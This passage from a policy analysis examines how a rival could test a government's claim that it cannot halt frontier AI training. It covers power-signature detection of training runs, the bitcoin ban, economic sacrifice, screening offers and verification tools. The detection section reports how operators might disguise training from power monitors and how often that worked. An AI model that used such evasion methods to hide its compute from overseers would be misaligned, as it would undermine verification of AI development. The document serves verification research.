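| Power use falls at all of a lab's known sites and stays low | The lab stops training and lacks the customers to keep its chips busy | The lab moves to sites that nobody has linked to it |
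| Building work stops | The lab no longer plans to train larger models | A shortage of money, equipment or electricity |

A fall in power use is better evidence of a halt if it begins when the order takes effect and lasts for months. The observer should also look for a matching rise elsewhere, including abroad. If power use falls at a lab's American sites while it rises at a data centre the lab could rent in the Gulf, the government may have driven the training out of the country instead of ending it. That would be consistent with a government that really cannot halt the lab, but the observer would want to know what it had done to stop the move.

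Construction can reveal more about what a government wants, because officials usually have to approve the site and its connection to the grid. Ministers who say they are doing everything possible to stop frontier training while rushing through permits for gigawatt-scale sites are choosing to help the labs. They could reply, perhaps correctly, that the new sites are for inference. A pause in building also proves little. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Wisconsin site in January 2025, when no government had ordered a halt.

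### Detecting training from its rhythm

A meter that records power several times a second could, in principle, be used to distinguish training from inference. In large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then exchange results, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Power use drops during each exchange. Inference has no such shared cycle, because users' requests arrive at random and the system keeps regrouping them.

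Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm. It has to cope with a beat that speeds up and slows down, since one overheated or faulty chip can delay all the others. They borrowed a technique that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use to follow a faint tone as its pitch changes:

1. A meter records the site's power for five minutes.
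2. The detector divides the recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame, compared with the others.
3. It looks for the strongest path through the frames, with a penalty each time the path jumps to a different frequency.
4. It reports training if the path's score is higher than inference alone would produce more than 1 per cent of the time.

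The score is an average over the frames:

score = (total strength along the path − total penalty for jumps) ÷ number of frames

A real training run has a strong rhythm that changes slowly, so some path through the frames scores well. In inference the strong points are scattered, so any path connecting them has to make large jumps, which lower its score. In one example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the threshold of about 0.91.

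When the operator did not try to hide the training runs, the detector found at least 96 per cent of them, with false alarms in 1 per cent of recordings that contained no training run. Simpler methods that look for a fixed frequency did much worse. One found 98 per cent of runs with a perfectly steady beat but only 23 per cent when the beat drifted moderately.

The researchers then tested eight ways an operator might disguise the rhythm. Only one, in an extreme form, often hid training from the detector, and its most successful version did so in 73 per cent of five-minute recordings. But a frontier training run lasts for weeks or months, so an inspector has many chances to catch it. The inspector cannot rely on any single recording, because a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the results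 from a whole day, with a threshold meant to give false alarms at only 0.1 per cent of innocent sites. With this method, they caught 44 per cent of the best-hidden runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day.

In a small experiment, the disguised runs also needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a model to the same standard. A lab with a fixed number of chips would therefore get only about a quarter to a half of the training it would otherwise get. If a rival's monitoring led a lab to disguise a run, it could slow the run considerably even without detecting it.

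These results come from simulated power traces, which Kimpson and colleagues generated from a model of a data centre because companies do not publish such detailed measurements. They took the training half of the model from published work, but built the inference half themselves and have not checked it against a real site. They measured the overhead of hiding training on a model with 30 million parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, and said they did not know whether the overhead would be as high at the frontier. The detector can also misclassify other regular patterns in power use as training, including those produced by some kinds of inference and by the chips' own power controls. An inspector would therefore have to learn each site's normal power use before accusing anyone.

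A rival cannot use this power-monitoring method from outside the country. The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent. Commercial electricity meters typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, and a thermal satellite takes only occasional snapshots. Someone would have to fit a meter at the data centre and protect it from tampering, so whether the government agreed to a rival's meters or inspectors would be a test of its sincerity.

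A government has easier access to data centres on its own territory. If it says it cannot halt training because it cannot tell training from inference, a rival can ask whether it has tried meters of this kind. The excuse is still reasonable while the evidence for the meters comes only from simulations. It would be much weaker if the method worked at a few real sites, because the equipment is modest and a verifier can add it to an existing building.

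### China's ban on bitcoin mining

China has tried to shut down a large computing industry, and outsiders tried to measure the result. Bitcoin miners, like AI labs, run specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. In 2021 Beijing banned mining, citing financial stability and energy conservation, according to Channels TV's *Bitcoin Mining In China Rebounds* (2025). Provinces began closing mines in earnest that June.

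Observers could track what happened through the bitcoin network's total computing power, or hashrate. It can be worked out from how fast miners solve the puzzles, and miners cannot change it by lying about where they are. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021), written for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, reported that the hashrate fell by 38 per cent in June 2021, which showed that many machines really had been switched off. The hashrate then rose by about 20 per cent over July and August, partly, it seems, because Chinese owners had moved some machines abroad.

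The Cambridge researchers also estimated each country's share, using location data from companies that pool miners' work. The estimates relied on internet addresses, which miners can disguise. The table gives China's share over time. The figures up to January 2022 are Cambridge's, and those for 2025 and 2026 come from Hashrate Index, an industry publication that uses a different method.

| Period | China's measured share of world bitcoin mining |
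|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| June 2021 | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 14.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 12.2% |

*New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China's share was already declining sharply before the crackdown, so the ban cannot explain the whole fall from 2019. But the figures of zero for July and August made the ban look completely successful. In October, *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated the practice" in China. An observer who accepted that would have concluded that Beijing could close a computing industry within weeks and keep it closed.

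The next batch of data, published in May 2022, put China's share of Bitcoin mining back at 22.3 per cent in September 2021, a rebound that CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) called rather abrupt. Nobody could have found or built that many secret sites in a month. According to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), it is more likely that many miners had kept working through July and August while hiding their location, then stopped hiding it. Mining in China therefore fell a great deal but did not stop.

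The location data had already given cause for doubt in August 2021, when they put 4.7 per cent of the world's mining in Ireland and 4.5 per cent in Germany. Rauchs knew of little or no evidence that mining was growing in either country, and he suspected that miners elsewhere were routing their connections through them. The reported figure of zero was also suspicious, because even a well-enforced ban usually leaves a few offenders. If a government used the labs' own figures to report that frontier training had fallen to zero, a rival should look for the same signs.

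China's share also understates how far its mining recovered, because mining was growing elsewhere too. The Cambridge figures imply that China had capacity for about 41 exahashes (41 billion billion guesses at a puzzle) per second in June 2021, when the closures were already under way. It had 30 in September and about 40 the following January, so measured mining was almost back to its June level within seven months.

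Mining has continued since. In November 2025 the data firm CryptoQuant put China's share at 15 to 20 per cent, according to Channels TV. Miners were taking advantage of cheap electricity and a data-centre boom in some provinces. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* put the share slightly lower, at 14.1 per cent, for the last quarter of that year. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* explains that its figures combine data from mining pools with data on machine sales and the software the machines run, so they are not strictly comparable with Cambridge's. Philpot put China's share at 12.2 per cent, or about 115 exahashes per second, by the third quarter of 2026. That is nearly three times the capacity of January 2022, but power use has probably grown much less because newer machines make more guesses for the same electricity.

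China's measured capacity fell by 8 per cent in the year to that quarter. Philpot attributes the fall to continued enforcement in Xinjiang, which may well have contributed, but bitcoin had also lost about half its value since October 2025, and miners in many countries were switching off old machines. American capacity fell by about 8 per cent in a single quarter without any crackdown. An observer who saw only the Chinese figure could easily have mistaken a change in the market for the effect of enforcement.

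If Beijing one day said that it could not stop its AI labs, it could cite its bitcoin ban as a sincere effort that some miners evaded, though the record only partly supports that description. The fall in mining in June 2021 shows that the authorities could shut down a large share of the industry within weeks. They did not keep it shut down, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they were unable to or had turned to other priorities. The miners who survived did so largely by using off-grid electricity and spreading their machines over small, scattered sites. That works for bitcoin because each machine can make its guesses almost independently of the others. The chips in a frontier training run have to exchange results about once a second, so scattering them in the same way would make training much harder.

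## Judging economic and political sacrifice

A government that says it cannot halt its labs may point to what it has lost by trying, such as economic growth, tax revenue, share values or the support of rich donors. These losses can be persuasive because they hurt people a leader depends on and outsiders can see many of them. Thousands of investors set share prices, and a donor who feels betrayed will probably complain in public.

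A sacrifice can count against a government's claim that it cannot halt its AI labs, because a government that can cut the value of its labs by billions evidently has some power over them. A government that truly cannot halt its labs does better to give up things that do not depend on controlling them, such as its own contracts with AI companies, tax breaks for data centres, campaign money and military AI projects.

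### What a halt would put at risk

The United States invests far more in AI than China does. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 per cent of GDP. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) projects that AI investment in China will roughly double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion). That is about two-thirds of one per cent of GDP.

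Estimates of how much this spending adds to American growth vary widely. *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, by the investment firm Apollo, credits AI investment with about 1.3 percentage points of growth over three quarters, or 65 per cent of the total. Furman gets a much smaller figure using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He estimates that by the third quarter of 2026 data-centre spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which does not count towards American output. The building boom alone had therefore raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent. Adding the stock-market boom, which makes shareholders richer and readier to spend, brings the figure to 0.6 per cent.

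Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) supports Furman on imports, finding that they offset roughly all of the growth from AI-related investment in the third quarter. A government that cited Apollo's figure as the economic loss from a halt would probably be exaggerating its sacrifice.

In Furman's model, if the boom ended and the stock-market gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point the year after. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*), so this would be unpleasant but well short of a recession. Furman stresses that this is one model, not the definitive truth. Losing 0.6 per cent of GDP would mean about $200 billion less output a year. Federal taxes usually take around 17 per cent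 of GDP, so the Treasury would lose perhaps $34 billion, plus whatever it would have collected on share-price gains. A halt to training might cost less, because companies would still want data centres for inference.

A government that halts its AI labs may be giving up mostly future gains, which an observer cannot measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far.

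Share prices would react first. By Furman's count, seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. But price movements would be hard to interpret. If a government announced a campaign against its labs and their shares barely moved, investors might think the campaign was insincere, or that it was sincere but would fail. If the shares collapsed, investors would be betting that the campaign could succeed, which would weaken the government's claim that it cannot halt the labs.

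China's labs have less income to lose. Their revenue covers less than 8 per cent of this year's spending, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all have negative cash flows, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026).

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment | About $840 billion a year | About $139 billion in 2026 |
| Share of GDP | 2.5% | About 0.65% |
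| Annual revenue from AI models | Over $100 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic together | About $10.7 billion |

A halt might improve Chinese AI companies' finances for a year or two. Beijing also accepted enormous stock-market losses during its technology crackdown. Its main sacrifice in halting its labs would be strategic, so a rival should give little weight to claims of lost profits.

Before giving a government credit for a loss, an observer can check who bears it, whether it will last, whether the government has also cut back its own AI projects, and whether the loss would have happened anyway.

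### Who bears the loss

A leader gives up little by harming a company he already dislikes. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on how customers such as the military could use its models. Rasser recounts that Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon's head, announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with the Pentagon.

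A defender of the Pentagon could call this a sacrifice made on principle. The Pentagon gave up some of the best models available, and inconvenienced its own contractors, so that no supplier could dictate how the military uses what it buys. But officials may instead have been punishing a company they disliked. On social media Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, accused Amodei of lying and of having "a god-complex". Rasser thinks an objective observer could reasonably see personal animosity in the government's treatment of the company that year, though his own argument does not depend on it.

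Neither reading would help an administration that said it wanted a halt. Anthropic had asked for tighter limits on AI, and the Pentagon punished it for asking. Competitors could also hope to take over its contracts, so the American industry lost little. The episode is relevant to whether Washington can halt its labs, because the Pentagon tried to cut a leading lab off from the whole defence industry. If Washington later said it had no power over its labs, a rival could ask why it had not threatened the same treatment for every lab that kept training. A court might block such a threat, but the administration would at least have tried it.

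A loss is more convincing when it falls on the leader's supporters. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports Trump. The administration would risk losing such gifts if it acted against OpenAI. Funds like MAGA Inc. must disclose their donors, so a rival could check whether the gifts had stopped, although donors can also give through groups that don't name them.

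Votes may partly make up for lost donations. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reports that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia in the November 2026 elections. A politician who stands up to the labs may therefore gain overall, so an observer should count the votes won as well as the donations lost.

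### Whether the loss lasts

Much of the income that companies appear to lose in a short halt is only delayed. If they received $100 billion three months late, the delay would cost them about $1.25 billion at an interest rate of 5 per cent. They would lose far more if customers left for a foreign competitor in the meantime. Share prices can also recover within days of an announcement that training will resume, so a government that was pretending could accept a steep fall and wait for the rebound.

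Some losses are harder to reverse. Researchers may emigrate, customers may sign long contracts elsewhere, and a company that cancels a data centre may lose its place in the queue for electricity. An observer should therefore check whether companies have cancelled their orders or only delayed them. The observer should also check whether the government has quietly promised the companies compensation. Taxpayers would then bear the cost, perhaps without noticing, and the labs could restart quickly.

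### The government's own projects

A government may lack power over private companies, but it can hardly claim to lack power over its own army and intelligence services. If it wants frontier training to end, it can stop training such models itself and stop paying labs to build better ones for it. It could still use finished models for translation or logistics. If its defence ministry keeps commissioning more capable systems while its diplomats say it cannot halt the labs, that is strong evidence that the government does not want a halt.

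A sincere government may keep its military projects going out of fear if the rival that demanded the halt is running similar ones. Refusing to cut them is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, though cutting them before the rival does is strong evidence of sincerity.

Secrecy makes it hard to verify that a government has cut a programme, because it could cancel the programme in its published budget and continue it in a classified one. A rival would want to see cancelled contracts, engineers looking for other work and idle data centres. Even then, it might miss a small team, though it would be less likely to miss a frontier training run.

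### Losses that would have happened anyway

A government can claim credit for a slowdown it did not cause. On October 30, 2026, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in market value in a day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, attributes the fall partly to alarm at how much the largest companies were spending on AI and partly to a poor forecast from the chipmaker Intel. If Washington had announced a measure against the labs that morning, it could have pointed to the losses as proof of its sacrifice.

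Chinese labs are slowing for reasons Beijing did not choose. In November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. The lab Z.AI then fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, and Moonshot AI warned that its main release cycle could stretch from six months to more than a year (ChinaTechNews.com, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects a shortage of money to matter even more in the long run. If Beijing ever presented longer gaps between models as restraint, a rival would have to work out how much of the delay came from US export controls and tight finances.

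The labs are the hardest case because some have begun to slow down voluntarily. In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on November 30, Amodei proposes laws including a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation. Companies already use AI for routine parts of this work, such as writing code to filter data. Amodei wants to prevent models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks they may soon be able to do.

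Amodei's speed limit would make a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to enhance future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic is already trying a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes both passages and finds the offer hopelessly small. He calculates that if six more generations of models separated us from an AI that nobody could stop, six 14-day waits would delay it by 84 days.

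Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company has paused general releases of new frontier models and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). OpenAI disclosed on the same day that it had paused training of its most capable models in September.

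These steps may delay AI very little, even though they sound like large sacrifices. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of each step.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to the same point |
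| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay saves so little time because Anthropic's other research continues during it. Lifland suspects that the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect, and all the estimates are very uncertain. Investors do not seem to have seen the plan as much of a sacrifice either, since Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement.

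As far as the companies have said, no government order prompted any of this. If an American official announced in January that frontier training had slowed since the autumn, the statement could be true without being evidence of any government effort. An observer should compare the dates of official acts with the dates of company decisions, and check whether labs that did not volunteer have slowed too. If only the volunteers have slowed, the government probably deserves no credit.

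Voluntary slowing by labs can also weaken a government's claim that it is politically unable to halt them. Amodei is asking for a law that would let the government block internal training runs as well as releases. A president could not easily blame industry resistance for the lack of such a law while the head of a leading lab was lobbying for it. The excuse would still partly hold, because other companies might fight the law and Amodei opposes a complete halt.

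### Gorbachev's concessions

The Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev is the standard example of a state that reassured its rivals by making sacrifices. In August 1985 Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests, although the United States continued its own. Under a treaty signed in December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops within two years, whatever the West did. He said he would also withdraw six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, along with units trained for assault landings and river crossings.

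In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Andrew Kydd explained why such acts changed Western minds. In his model, two states would both gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other would rather exploit it. A trustworthy state can make a concession that is small enough to survive if the other side takes advantage, yet large enough that an aggressive state would not risk it. Gorbachev's cuts fit this description because the forward tanks and bridging units he gave up would have been important for invading Western Europe, but the Soviet army could defend its own territory without them.

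Brent Scowcroft, who became President Bush's national security adviser in January 1989, still suspected after the speech that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western alliance, and the new administration spent months reviewing its policy. Most of the remaining doubters changed their minds only after Moscow had carried out withdrawals and, late that year, let communist governments fall across Eastern Europe.

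Sceptics think the Soviet Union had little choice. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that economic decline pushed Moscow into retreat. Western estimates commonly put its military spending at 15 to 20 per cent of output, a heavy burden for a stagnant economy. On this view, an aggressive leader who had run out of money might have made similar cuts and hoped to rebuild later, so the cuts would be weak evidence of what Gorbachev wanted.

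Lack of money explains Moscow's decision to cut its army better than its choice of which units to cut. Moscow could have saved money by disbanding half-empty divisions at home and leaving its best tanks in Germany. Economic weakness probably made the concessions more likely, but their design still gave the West good reason to revise its beliefs. Similarly, a government short of money reveals little to its rivals by closing its oldest data centres, but if it closes the ones best suited to frontier training, it gives up something that an insincere government would want to keep.

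The parallel is limited because Gorbachev was cutting an army that obeyed him. A government that really cannot control its labs can't make them cut back, so the closest it can come to his cuts is to cut its own military AI projects.

### When the prize seems worth any sacrifice

Powerful AI might be worth more to a government than anything the Soviet Union gave up. A sceptic could therefore object that a government only pretending to be unable to halt its labs would accept even a deep recession, like any other sunk cost, if it expected lasting dominance, because it could hope to earn the losses back.

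The objection is strong against losses of money. It is weaker against repeated losses of time that let rivals catch up, because these reduce the feigner's chance of getting the prize at all. As an invented example, suppose that being believed would raise the feigner's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, since its rival would hold back. Each sacrifice sets its labs back six weeks and lowers that chance by 5 points. With P for the value of the prize and n for the number of sacrifices, pretending stops being worthwhile when:

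n × 0.05 × P > 0.20 × P

P cancels out, so the fifth sacrifice makes pretending a losing strategy whatever the prize is worth. A sincere government would find the same delays easier to bear because it wants training to stop anyway, though it too may worry about falling behind.

The effects of real delays may not simply add together. Lifland estimates that it would take 14 to 21 delays like Anthropic's to set dangerous capabilities back by six weeks. A secret military project could make up the lost time. If finishing slightly ahead is enough to win, a government's chance of winning may also fall very little until its lead is almost gone. A government feigning inability could therefore make several sacrifices with little effect on its chances, and stop just before that changed.

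The rival may also run out of time to observe sacrifices. Amodei thinks American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's. Five real setbacks of six weeks each would add up to about seven months, enough to erase a lead at the lower end of that range. Gorbachev had more than four years to convince the West, but a government worried about the next generation of AI models may have to decide after seeing only one or two sacrifices.

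## Testing the claim with offers and requests

A rival that only watches for laws, prosecutions and sacrifices depends on what the other government chooses to do. It can also use screening, which means making offers or requests that sincere and insincere governments would answer differently. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz described the standard example of insurance in 1976. An insurer cannot see which customers are likely to make claims, so it sells a cheap policy that leaves the customer to pay much of any loss and an expensive one that covers everything. Careful customers tend to buy the cheap policy and risky customers the expensive one, so the insurer can use their choices to tell them apart.

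A rival's offer should likewise appeal to a government that wants a halt and put off one that wants training to continue. No offer will separate the two perfectly, because a sincere government may refuse for reasons unconnected with its labs. Suppose, to invent an example, that a rival asks to install meters in data centres, and that 60 per cent of sincere governments would agree but only 10 per cent of those pretending. Agreement is then six times as likely from a sincere government, but refusal is only 2.25 times as likely from a pretending one (90 per cent against 40), because many sincere governments would refuse in order to protect secrets.

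The rival can improve the test by asking why the government refused, removing that obstacle and repeating the request. If a more discreet meter cut refusals by sincere governments to 10 per cent, while governments feigning inability still refused 90 per cent of the time, a feigning government would be nine times as likely to refuse as a sincere one. It makes sense to start with requests that intrude very little, since a government has few innocent reasons to refuse them.

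### Asking for one small halt

The least intrusive request is for a brief halt using powers the government has already used. Washington could hardly call this impossible after June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to shut down two models. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, reports that it then restricted access to OpenAI's models. A rival could ask Washington to suspend one training run for two weeks, and let it choose the lab and the date. The rival could also ask the Pentagon to stop ordering more capable models. Patell and Guest mention military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, and American federal contracts normally let the government cancel for its own convenience.

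A rival learns little about what a government wants from its agreement to a two-week halt, because so short a delay barely affects its labs. But if the halt works, the government can no longer claim that its orders have no effect on the labs. The rival can then ask for a month-long halt, and then for a halt at two labs at once, and note which request the government refuses and what reason it gives. A sincere government should meet a real obstacle at about the point where its lawyers said it would, while one that is pretending is more likely to claim an obstacle when the halt begins to hurt.

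A government may still refuse in good faith. Its lawyers may fear that a court would use a trivial case to strike down a power they are saving for an emergency. Stopping one lab also sends its customers to competitors, and a leader who does so at a foreign rival's request may look weak. The rival can meet these objections by keeping the request private and accepting a substitute of about the same size. If the government proposes its own substitute, that is some evidence of good faith. If it rejects every version, it is probably unwilling.

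### Offering evidence against a named lab

If a government says it does not know what its labs are doing, a rival can share any evidence its intelligence services have of an undeclared training run, such as an address, a date or a record of chip purchases. The government can look at the evidence without committing to anything, so a refusal to look is hard to excuse.

What happens after an offer or request can reveal more than the government's reply. In 2011 the United States gave Pakistan the locations of two sites in its tribal areas where militants were making bombs. According to American officials, the militants left both sites before Pakistani troops arrived, and Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, took surveillance images to Islamabad to complain. Pakistan's army denied that it had warned anyone. The episode gave the Americans some evidence, but it didn't settle whether the army's leaders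 were responsible, because one sympathetic officer could have leaked the information against orders.

A rival that knows of three hidden sites could disclose one to the government and watch all three. If the lab empties only the disclosed site within days, someone in the government probably warned it. However, a government that is only pretending it can't halt its labs also learns how much the rival can see, and can hide the next site better.

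A sincere government may have good reason not to act on evidence from a rival. The rival might have forged it to damage a competitor. If the rival obtained it by spying, a court might not admit it, and prosecutors cannot build a case on a source they are not allowed to question. The rival should therefore supply leads that local officials can check for themselves, such as the location of an electricity connection. If officials confirm the lead and still do nothing, they can no longer say they did not know.

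### Offering to slow down together

Governments often justify letting their labs continue by citing what rival countries might do. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance was asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. A rival can remove this excuse by offering to slow its own labs at the same time.

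The offer can help a weak government win votes at home, though it cannot give that government the power to stop its labs. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, cite reporting that technology lobbyists turned Congress against regulation by arguing that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. They think Chinese officials backed away from stricter proposals for a similar reason. A president who wanted a halt could use Beijing's offer to counter that argument, and so would want legislators to know about it. A president who was only pretending to be unable to halt the labs would rather keep it quiet. The rival can also see whether the excuse changes. If a government blamed its constitution until it received the offer, then began to talk about cheating, the constitution was probably not its main reason.

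How much a refusal reveals depends on whether a joint slowdown would be in the other country's interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, a refusal is suspicious. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) also finds that both countries gain from mutual restraint, but that mutual racing is an equilibrium too, meaning that neither country would gain by slowing down alone. An agreement lasts only while each country has time to answer a secret advance by the other. Between equals, this means that any lead too short to answer must also be too short to win with. A sincere government that thinks a few weeks' lead would be decisive could therefore reasonably turn down the offer.

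The two countries also have different reasons for caution. The leader may worry about losing its advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that even a slowdown that keeps the leader ahead lets the follower catch up sooner afterwards. The follower may object to staying behind, and Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently second. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has also warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise.

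The rival can design its offer around these fears. Steps of two or three weeks, each depending on the last, limit what either side loses if the other cheats. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that both countries agree in advance to slow specified work when certain warning signs appear, such as a rapid rise in how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, accepts that nobody can verify such a deal perfectly and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that neither side would gain from it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much larger agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. A sincere but weak government could accept a short reciprocal step long before it could carry out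 an agreement of that size.

It would be too early to treat a refusal today as proof that a government is only pretending it cannot halt its labs. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judged in September that neither country was ready to slow down or pretending to be. The offer becomes a test once a government says it wants a halt. It also tests the country making the offer, which would be bluffing if it could not stop its own labs.

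### Offering technical help

A government that says it lacks the expertise to supervise its labs should welcome expert help. The rival has to offer help that is of little use to a government that wants training to continue. Money, chips and engineers are unsuitable because a government feigning inability would accept them and pass the benefit to its labs.

The kinds of help that are safest to offer are poor tests of a government's claim that it cannot halt its labs. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that sharing technical insights could give away a lead of some months, which might matter greatly if progress sped up, and that non-technical subjects, such as frameworks for managing risk, are less risky to share. But any government can send officials to a workshop on risk management, so their attendance would not show whether the claim is true.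 The Carnegie Endowment (2026) favours sharing ways to test models for dangerous new abilities, such as discovering novel pathogens or escaping human control. These methods would make a sincere regulator more competent, but a lab could also use them to improve a model before release.

Tools for checking what data centres are doing are a better offer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, judged research on verification to be one of the more suitable areas for rivals to share. These tools do not make a model more capable, and a regulator who installs them can no longer claim not to know what the data centres are doing. A government that is only pretending it cannot halt its labs therefore has a reason to decline the tools, or to accept them and never install them.

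A sincere government may decline a rival's equipment because it fears the equipment could secretly be used for spying. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that worries about intent, access, security and relative advantage will complicate any American-Chinese talks on AI safety. The rival can reduce the fear of spying by publishing the design and letting the other government build the equipment itself. If that government then neither builds it nor proposes an alternative, its claim that it lacks expertise is hard to believe.

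### Asking for meters, inspectors and contact with staff

Access to the labs is the most intrusive request, and a government can often say, correctly, that the technology is not ready. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale use of AI chips. Three rely on people: national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The other three are technical: devices that read the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, and security features inside the chips. The methods based on people need relatively little preparation, but determined cheats could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress.

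Scher and Thiergart (2024) also conclude, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, that inspectors could start visiting data centres immediately to count chips and install cameras that would show if any were removed. They find that most other verification methods would need years of research.

| Measure | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews and protected whistleblowing | Whether staff know of a secret training run | Nearly ready, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
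| Visits to count chips, with cameras left behind | Whether declared chips stay where they are | Ready, if the government grants access |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | That the chips can serve users but cannot efficiently join a large training run | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| Sensors, with inspectors re-running samples of the work | Whether a lab's account of its computing adds up | Has unsolved technical problems and needs a data centre that both sides trust |
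| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | Whether the chip is doing the declared work | One version could take under two years to design and test |
| Security features inside the chip | A detailed log of what the chip did | Has severe security problems, and some chips may need replacing |

The two-year estimate for the tamper-proof processor dates from November 2024, but the field as a whole is still immature. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI. That November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) set out three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers. They said the mechanisms varied in maturity and that practical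 arrangements would need more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper is mild evidence that experts on both sides can discuss the subject.

Re-running samples can support compute accounting, in which a data centre tries to show that its chips had no time left for a forbidden training run. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If the operator's records and the inspectors' checks account for 95 per cent of that time, the remaining 3.6 million chip-hours are equivalent to 5,000 chips running all month. Scher and Thiergart warn that several groups of chips of about that size might be combined for a large training run, so even a small gap matters.

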